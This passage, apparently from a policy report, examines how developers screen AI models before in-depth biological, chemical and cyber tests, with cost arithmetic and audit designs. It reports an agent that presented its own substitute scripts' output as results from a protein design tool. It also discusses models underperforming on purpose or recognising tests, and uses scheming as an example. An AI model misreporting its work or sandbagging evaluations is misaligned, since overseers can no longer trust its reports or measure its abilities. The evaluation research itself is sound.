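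Under the earlier decision rule, a $200,000 test that could avoid a $100 million loss is worth running if the chance of danger is above one in 400. A company that adopts costly safeguards because it can't rule out danger presumably puts the chance well above that. So the biological tests were worth running even if all three models were harmless, and an eight-hour trigger would have skipped them. However, these three models can't be used to estimate a miss rate, because they were chosen on the basis that their developers were worried. An estimate would also have to count the models with short horizons whose biological tests found nothing.

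### Tests of expert knowledge

Developers can measure the advisory skill more directly with questions that only specialists tend to answer well. The best-known set, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures whether a model can help troubleshoot practical problems in virology experiments. It is part of a suite that SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. A related test covers work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high-priority.

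Models built for other purposes do well on these tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a coding model that scored roughly on par with human experts on both, but no better than other open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only virology questions and that Beam, the company's model for coding, reasoning and agentic work, was among the highest scorers.

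These results suggest that a model could have a modest agentic score and strong biological knowledge without anyone having intended it, because a coding model can apparently match experts on virology questions without being a biology product. In the earlier examples of missed cases, a developer deliberately trained a mediocre model on virology.

Whether a model counts as "expert level" depends heavily on the test. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent and several earlier models with human baselines on three sets of questions.

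| Test | Human baseline | Models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile PhD expert) and 80% (expert consensus) | All above the first, none above the second |
| Protocol troubleshooting, open-ended | 42% (median expert) and 54% (expert consensus) | All below both |

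The format may explain much of the difference. The third test is a set of 108 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI rewrote as open-ended questions. For the multiple-choice version, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lists 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, close to the human experts' 79%. The open-ended version is probably nearer to real use, since a novice with a failed experiment doesn't have a list of answers to choose from. A month after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported the same pattern in a comparison for its open-weight models. All the models scored above the baseline on the virology test and below the baseline on the open-ended one.

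The virology baselines differ too, at 21.1% in Reflection's report and 40% in OpenAI's. The two companies probably used different questions or scoring rules. A framework that sets its trigger at "expert level" therefore has to specify which version of the test it uses and who the experts were.

Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI never treated as High in biology, scored above OpenAI's virology baseline. A trigger set at the average human score would have prompted in-depth biological tests of GPT-4o, probably a false alarm. An eight-hour time horizon trigger would not have prompted those tests for GPT-5. Since a missed case is worse than a false alarm, a question test is the safer screen for biology even though it raises more false alarms.

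A virology test also costs much less than measuring a task horizon, because it consists of a few hundred questions that a computer can mark. A developer that measures the horizon only to decide whether to run this first domain test spends more on the screen than on the test itself.

Other general scores may be better guides than the horizon. As described earlier, scores on ordinary benchmarks correlated closely with hazardous biological knowledge across older chat models of very different ability. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using general science questions alongside biology benchmarks, because the general questions can capture jumps that specialised tests miss. For a developer who wants one general screen for biology, a science test seems more sensible than a software test.

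Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI concentrates on biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses them as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category, so the biological tests also act as a screen for chemical danger. Among the older chat models, general scores were also a slightly weaker guide to hazardous knowledge in chemistry than in biology. Both the general screen and the biological tests might therefore miss a model that was unusually strong in chemistry but ordinary in biology.

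### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models have no agentic score. Biological sequence models, for example, learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict what a mutation will do or to generate new proteins and genes. One such model, Evo 2, works on genomes and can't follow an instruction to repair a program, so its task horizon is undefined rather than low. A developer that recorded the missing score as zero would exempt the model from domain tests for a reason unrelated to its biological ability.

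There are too many such tools to test each one in depth. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Most are probably harmless, so evaluators need a screen. But it has to measure something other than general ability.

For this reason, under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a developer may treat its model as safe only if the model scores low and is also "not specially trained on chemical or biological data". If it was specially trained on such data, the more thorough evaluations apply whatever the scores. METR adds that biological design tools may need evaluations and safeguards that the template doesn't cover.

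The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar but narrower exception. It exempts models trained with little computation, unless they were trained mainly on biological sequences. It also exempts models expected to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators, but doesn't repeat the exception there, so, read literally, this second exemption would cover a sequence model. The Forum probably had language models in mind, but a developer copying the wording should add the exception to both exemptions.

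Developers can apply a rule about training data before training starts, which gives it a practical advantage over a score. The rule works well for a model like Evo 2 and less well for a language model trained on a lot of biology. METR's test is whether the developer used more biological data than is usual for a large language model, but the usual amount changes as developers add more scientific material to ordinary training. Reflection, for example, emphasized science, mathematics and code when selecting Beam's training data, and it is hard to say how much biology would have been more than usual.

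Once a sequence model is in scope, evaluators need tests suited to it. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) said that no framework comparable to those for language models existed, and built one. It measures how well the model predicts viral sequences and how closely its predictions about mutations and virulence match laboratory results. These are component skills, so a high score would be a reason for further tests, not evidence that someone could make a weapon with the model.

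Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect humans and related organisms out of its training data. The released model did poorly on the mutation test, with an average rank correlation of about 0.03 between its predictions and the laboratory results. However, Wei and colleagues concluded that leaving out such data may not be a reliable safeguard on its own. Filtering the training data is therefore not enough reason to exempt a sequence model from testing.

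Ordinary language models can write biological sequences too, and most safety tests wouldn't detect a dangerous one. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) points out that current benchmarks measure harm mainly from natural language. To assess a generated protein, an evaluator needs specialised software that predicts its structure and likely toxicity. A language model could therefore do well on a text-based safety test without anyone having checked its biological outputs.

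### Agents that use biological tools

The horizon becomes more relevant when a language model uses a sequence model. The language model plans the work and runs the software, and the sequence model makes the specialised predictions. Testing either model alone could understate what the two can do together.

In July 2025, SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with a design tool, but the agent could neither install nor run it. Instead, the agent wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Better general agentic skill would probably have fixed the installation problem, so a general metric might be a useful warning sign for the danger of agents using such tools.

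Researchers have since built tests for such work. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models use protein design tools, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on biological tasks relevant to biosecurity. *ABC-Bench* notes that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 already performed strongly on biological research tasks when they had suitable tools. GPT-5's horizon was far below eight hours, so even for agentic biology an evaluator would do better to measure biological tasks directly.

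The developer of an open sequence model can't control which agent will operate it. The developer can test the model with the best agent available at release, but the result will go out of date as soon as a more capable agent appears, even though the sequence model hasn't changed.

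## Designs that reduce missed cases

An eight-hour trigger on the task horizon would have exempted Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from biological tests in 2025. A developer can reduce such misses by requiring more than one kind of evidence before exempting a model.

METR's template for developers behind the frontier exempts a model from the in-depth process only if the model scores below a set limit on every general benchmark in a list, scores below set limits on cheap benchmarks for each dangerous domain, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. The last condition covers the biological sequence models discussed earlier. METR calls the limits "thresholds", but this report calls them trigger levels.

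METR gives reference scores but leaves the limits blank. It says the domain limits should be significantly below the scores of human experts and of the reference models. In the example below, only the reference scores are real.

| What the benchmark covers | Reference score | Limit | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 74% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 65% | 58% |
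| Programming (HumanEval) | 91.0% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 71% |
| Biology (BioLP-Bench) | 20% (GPT-4o), 38.4% (average expert) | 15% | 21% |
| Cyber (eyeballvul) | 13.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 10% | 6% |
| AI research (LiveCodeBench) | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 35% | 27% |

The model is well behind GPT-4o in general ability but slightly ahead of it on biology. A general screen would have exempted it, but under METR's template the biology score alone starts the in-depth process. The developer then looks for tasks that any dangerous model could do but this one can't, even after fine-tuning and with the best available tools. It might also ask non-experts to attempt safe laboratory tasks with and without the model. A committee and an outside organisation review the report and decide which dangers it rules out.

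From then on, the developer repeats the process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested this way, and at least every six months. This schedule is similar to the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

These repeat rules apply only once a model has failed a condition. If a model stays below every limit, the developer runs the screening benchmarks during development and before release but never has to run the in-depth process, however long people use the model. The developer still publishes the model's scores and discusses them with an outside auditor every three to six months, so outsiders can check the screening decision.

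The template's example limits refer to the best models of early 2024, which many small models have since overtaken. A developer using these limits today would have to test nearly every model or raise the limits, and raising them safely requires evidence that models at the higher level are harmless.

### Two screens instead of one

The benefit of a second screen depends on how often it misses the same models as the first. In the earlier illustration with a correlation of 0.7, a general screen missed 19% of dangerous models. Suppose a set of domain benchmarks misses 10%, and the developer runs domain tests whenever either screen flags a model. If the errors are independent, both screens miss 0.19 × 0.10, or 1.9%, of dangerous models. If the errors overlap completely, the general screen misses every model the benchmarks miss, so the combined miss rate is 10%.

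Adding domain benchmarks also increases false alarms. In that illustration, the general screen flagged 141 of the 977 harmless models. If the domain benchmarks flag a fifth of the remaining 836, the developer has about 167 more false alarms. The next table compares adding the benchmarks with lowering the general trigger level, assuming each test costs $200,000 and excluding the cost of the benchmarks.

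| Change to the general screen | Extra domain tests | Extra dangerous models caught | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the trigger from 1 to 0.5 | 150 | 3 | $10 million |
| Lower the trigger from 1 to 0 | 340 | 4 | $17 million |
| Add domain benchmarks, independent errors | 171 | 4 | $9 million |
| Add domain benchmarks, overlapping errors | 169 | 2 | $16 million |

If the two screens' errors are independent, adding the second screen catches about as many dangerous models as using a much lower trigger, and requires half as many tests. But the developer would do better to lower the trigger to 0.5 if the errors overlap.

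If a developer trains a mediocre model heavily on virology, its general agentic score stays low while its virology score rises, so a virology screen catches a model that the general screen misses. But a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance by the model lowers both scores, so both screens can miss the same model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, this limits how much any combination of tests can reveal. A developer can make the screens' errors more independent by giving them to different teams with different tools, though this won't help much against a model that recognises both as tests.

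Adding screens also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model has an independent 5% chance of exceeding each of the six limits in the invented example above, it has a 26% chance of exceeding at least one.

A developer that requires both screens to fire misses more dangerous models than it would using either screen alone. With the same miss rates and independent errors, it catches 0.81 × 0.90 of dangerous models and misses 27%. A framework should therefore specify whether its conditions are joined by "and" or "or". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses the cautious "or" rule to decide who may have access to a model, assigning the model to the highest tier that any one criterion indicates.

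### Domain benchmarks as the only screen

A developer could also drop the general score and screen with domain benchmarks alone, which is the direction Microsoft intends to take. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats benchmarks as the quick, cheap and less accurate stage of testing, and red-teaming as the expensive one. It cites *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett and colleagues, 2024), whose main recommendation is to benchmark early and red-team often. Choosing a trigger level for this design requires running the same models through both stages and checking how closely the results agree. That comparison should include models with low benchmark scores, or it will suffer from verification bias.

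The most detailed tiered proposal of 2026 is *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office but doesn't represent the Commission's position. It recommends starting with simplified tests that take few resources, because a model that clearly fails one probably can't manage the realistic task. Evaluators move on to a more demanding test if the result is inconclusive, if the model does too well for the test to measure its ability, or if something else suggests a higher risk.

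One example uses three benchmarks to test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval comes first because it is cheap to run and shows the model the code that contains the flaw. Success is weak evidence of danger because an attacker wouldn't have that help, but a model that fails even with it is less likely to be dangerous. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive to run.

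When screening tests run in sequence, a model has to do well on each to reach the next, so every test is a chance to miss a dangerous one. If each of three tests caught 95% of dangerous models, and their errors were independent, the sequence would catch only 86%. Easy early tests keep those losses small, so an easy test is a better first choice than whichever benchmark is cheapest. In biology, a general agentic metric can miss dangerous models because it requires skills that a dangerous advisory model doesn't need.

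Domain benchmarks also have weaknesses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that some models could answer many questions from an old public set of security investigations without using the investigation tools. Leaked answers raise scores, so they mostly cause false alarms. But the effect differed between models, so leaks can also make a reference model look stronger than it is and a new one look safely weaker by comparison. The study also found that spending more on each task changed some scores.

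Refusals are a bigger problem here than in general tests, because a model that refuses to answer virology questions gets a low score even if it could answer them correctly. The developer therefore needs a version of the model that rarely refuses, even for the first stage.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a measure that takes even fewer resources, called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A developer can measure it on scientific papers during training, before the model can take an ordinary test. An unusually large improvement on virology papers might reveal a model that specializes in virology even though its general score looks ordinary, but it wouldn't show whether the model could use what it had learned to help anyone.

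Domain benchmarks can't cover a danger that nobody has thought to test. A general score at least shows when a model has become much more capable, which is a reason to look for new dangers. A developer that already has a general measure therefore has good reason to keep it alongside the domain benchmarks.

### Skills that have to come first

The screens so far rely on correlations, which can break down for unusual models. Another approach is to look for skills a model must have before it can be dangerous. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these precursory capabilities and defines them as "but for" skills, without which a certain action is impossible. For instance, a thief can't break into a vault without being able to pick its lock, and can't pick the lock without good hand-eye coordination.

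Pistillo and Stix base their idea of "precursory capabilities" on nuclear safety, where engineers map the chain of events that could lead to an accident. For each dangerous capability, they would arrange the skills it requires in zones leading up to a "red line". Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A model must be able to reason about the fact that other people can affect it before it can reason about undermining their oversight. Developers would report each precursory capability to a government AI safety institute when they first found it, before releasing the model. Pistillo and Stix contrast this with company frameworks, whose thresholds describe levels of capability that don't necessarily depend on one another.

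If a dangerous capability requires a certain skill, a model without that skill can't have the capability, however its developer trained it. A screen for the skill can therefore miss a dangerous model only if the evaluator measures the skill badly or is wrong that the capability requires it.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind testing for a precursor skill to get warning of a dangerous capability. There must be no route to the dangerous capability that bypasses the precursor, evaluators must bring out the model's full ability, and the gap between the precursor and the danger must be large enough for someone to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some skills predictably come first, such as basic programming before writing code with a complicated hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify assuming that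 a precursor will come first, and that a precursor and a danger could arrive together if both depend on a third factor.

They are more optimistic about misuse than about autonomous models. Experts may know the routes open to a human attacker well enough to say which steps are unavoidable, but a model acting alone might find a route that no human would think of.

When a person misuses a model, the person can supply some of the skills the attack requires, such as planning in a biological attack, so the model does not need them. Evaluators therefore need separate lists of precursory capabilities for models that act alone and for models that advise people.

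The choice of skill also determines how much warning the developer gets. One of the simplest skills in the scheming example is the ability to achieve goals, but a trigger based on it would fire for every useful agent. A skill closer to the red line would cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to act.

### Time limits

A time limit catches missed cases without relying on a score. If a developer had to run domain tests on every exempt model within six months of its release, it would test specialists with low general scores, models that underperformed on the screen, and models that became more dangerous when better tools appeared.

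The main weakness is that a dangerous model could be in public use for six months before anyone tested it. For an open-weight model, the testing deadline has to come before release.

Developers also replace small models often. If a company releases a new version every five months and each release restarts the time limit on skipping domain tests, no version ever reaches the limit. The limit should run from the last domain test of any model in the series. Testing 40 exempt series twice a year at $200,000 per round would cost $16 million a year, so a developer might prefer a one-year limit for its weakest models.

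### Expert discretion

Experts can act on information that a score doesn't contain. OpenAI's staff can do this when they judge whether a model has a "plausible chance" of being dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum says research and assessment teams often look for training runs that could produce a large jump in capability. They consider whether the company plans a major launch, how much computation the model needs, whether it has a better architecture or algorithm, and what types of input it accepts.

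But these experts usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and an expert who decides not to order tests may leave no record of why. It would be safer to let experts add tests but never waive them, and to have them write down their reasons whether or not they add any. Most developers already keep the assessment team separate from the development team, according to the Forum.

Outside review would also help reduce missed cases. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues for independent assessment where consequences are severe, assumptions are contested, or institutional incentives threaten credible review. Any one of these conditions would be enough, and a decision to exempt a borderline model may meet all three. Yet companies often leave outside review optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)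 gave one developer with a two-stage design only 25% for outside vetting of its test methods, partly because it sought advice only "as deemed appropriate".

Outside evaluators also need enough time and access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access. At the lightest level, which might suit minor updates, evaluators could query the model but not examine its internal workings. Large jumps in capability would call for deeper access and more disclosure.

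This saves effort, but someone has to decide whether an update is minor before the evaluators start. If a major update is mistaken for a minor one, the evaluators have the least access to the model they most need to examine. They should be able to ask for deeper access when their first results are surprising.

### Random tests of exempt models

None of these designs tells a developer how many dangerous models it still misses. To find out, it could choose some exempt models at random and run full domain tests on them. If it tests each exempt model with probability s, and m of them are dangerous, the chance of catching at least one is

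1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

This assumes that the domain test always detects danger.

| Share of exempt models tested | One missed case | Five missed cases | Twenty missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If the developer randomly tests 10% of the models that the screen clears, and five dangerous models have been cleared, it has a 41% chance of catching at least one of them. That chance falls to 34% if the domain test detects danger only 80% of the time. Random testing is a good way to discover that a screen fails often, but it will probably miss any individual dangerous model.

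A run of clean results still sets an upper limit on the share of exempt models that are dangerous. Suppose the developer tests 30 randomly chosen exempt models and finds none dangerous. If a share x of exempt models were dangerous, the chance of 30 clean results would be (1 − x)³⁰. This falls to 5% when x is 9.5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one exempt model in ten is dangerous. Dividing three by the number of clean tests is a common shortcut for estimating this limit.

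That limit applies to the share of exempt models that are dangerous, not to the share of dangerous models that the screen misses. It is also much too high to show whether the trigger level is right. For a $200,000 test and a $100 million loss, the earlier break-even chance was one in 400. Showing that fewer than one in 400 exempt models are dangerous would take about 1,200 clean tests, at a cost of $240 million. No developer has that many models, so developers would have to pool their results.

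Kaur shows that clean results become less informative as the danger becomes rarer. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives no harmful output in response to 520 prompts. This lowers the odds that its harm rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by only 23%. The same calculation applies to exempt models. If a developer thinks it equally likely that one in 100 or one in 200 exempt models is dangerous, clean results from 30 exempt models lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 46%.

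The developer can get more from the same budget by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 20 of its 100 exempt models score just below the trigger. It could test half of those and a tenth of the other 80, for 18 tests. Each dangerous model found in the first group would then count as two in the estimate, and each one found in the second group would count as ten. As long as the developer chooses randomly within each group and records the sampling rates, it can estimate the total number of dangerous exempt models without the bias that comes from testing only suspicious ones.

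### Testing every frontier model

If a developer runs domain tests on every frontier model and screens only smaller ones, the screen cannot cause it to miss a dangerous capability in its strongest models. OpenAI's rule that every frontier model is in scope is similar, as is the European requirement for a full assessment before release.

This adds little cost, because leading models would trigger almost any sensible screen anyway. A developer that releases six such models a year would spend $1.2 million on tests at $200,000 each. This approach would also have caught all three models from 2025 that an eight-hour trigger would have missed in biology.

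The weakness is that the word "frontier" is ambiguous. OpenAI and its critics disagreed over whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model. A developer can reduce the ambiguity by naming a measurable rule in advance, such as including all models within ten points of its best one on a capability index. Such a rule would still exclude specialist models and small open-weight models, so those would need domain benchmarks or a data rule.

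### Are domain tests cheap enough to drop the screen?

If a screen costs S, a domain test costs C, and a share t of models trigger the screen, screening costs S + tC per model on average. Testing every model costs C. Screening therefore saves money only if

S < (1 − t) × C

If the domain test costs $200,000 and a fifth of models trigger the screen, the screen must cost less than $160,000 to save money. If automation cuts the cost of the domain test to $20,000, that limit falls to $16,000. If nine models in ten trigger the screen, it must cost less than a tenth of the domain test. These limits ignore missed cases, so the screen should cost even less.

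Automated cyber tests may already be cheap enough to run without a screen. The AI Security Institute paid about $10 per run on average with a large token budget, so a thousand runs would cost about $10,000 in computing. A developer needs about as many runs to measure a task horizon, which means screening with one would save little. It also saves little as a screen for autonomy tests or virology questions, so there is no good reason to use a task horizon to decide whether a model gets any of these tests.

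Some dangerous capability tests remain expensive. Automation does little to reduce the weeks that people spend in a laboratory trial, and models keep becoming too capable for automated cyber ranges that take months to build. Expert red-teaming doesn't fully replace human trials either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that these exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what people could do using an ordinary web search. The exercises therefore don't measure uplift. Developers still need to decide which models justify a human trial, but cheap domain tests suit that decision better than a general score.

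### Objections to testing in tiers

One objection is that a screening test can give false reassurance. A developer that exempts a model from further testing may later describe it as safe, when it only knows that the model scored badly on a different test. Barnett and Thiergart think imperfect evaluations can provide useful information, but they object to using them to argue that a model is safe without justifying the assumptions behind that argument. They want developers to publish those assumptions for outside experts to review, and they would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions are very likely to hold.

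Publishing the assumptions would be a clear improvement. A developer could also describe an exempt model as "not tested for biological danger" instead of "low risk". The proposed halt is harder to apply here, because somebody has to screen systems to decide which are high-risk before testing them in depth.

Another objection is that developers will aim to stay just below the trigger. This does no harm if they make a less capable model, but they can also lower the score without making the model less dangerous, for example by using a weak scaffold or choosing a version of the benchmark on which the model scores lower. They can also exploit noise. If a model is exactly at the trigger level, each measurement has an even chance of falling below it, so a developer that measures three times and reports the lowest score has an 87.5% chance of avoiding domain tests. The Frontier Model Forum says some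 developers write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, which makes this harder.

Random checks would also discourage developers from evading domain tests. Suppose that avoiding these tests saves a developer $1 million in work and delay, and an auditor properly repeats the screen on one in ten exempt models. Evasion is then profitable on average unless getting caught costs the developer at least $10 million. A safety margin also limits the damage from evasion, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies often leave out the margins that regulatory documents call for.

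The best argument for keeping tiers, rather than testing every model in depth, is that skilled evaluators are scarce, so testing more models may mean testing each one less well. In the earlier illustration, a general screen sent 81% of the 23 dangerous models on to a domain test. If that test detects 80% of those models, the developer finds about 15 of the 23. If testing all 1,000 models lowered the detection rate to 50%, the developer would find only 11 or 12. Testing every model would find more only if the detection rate stayed above about 65%.
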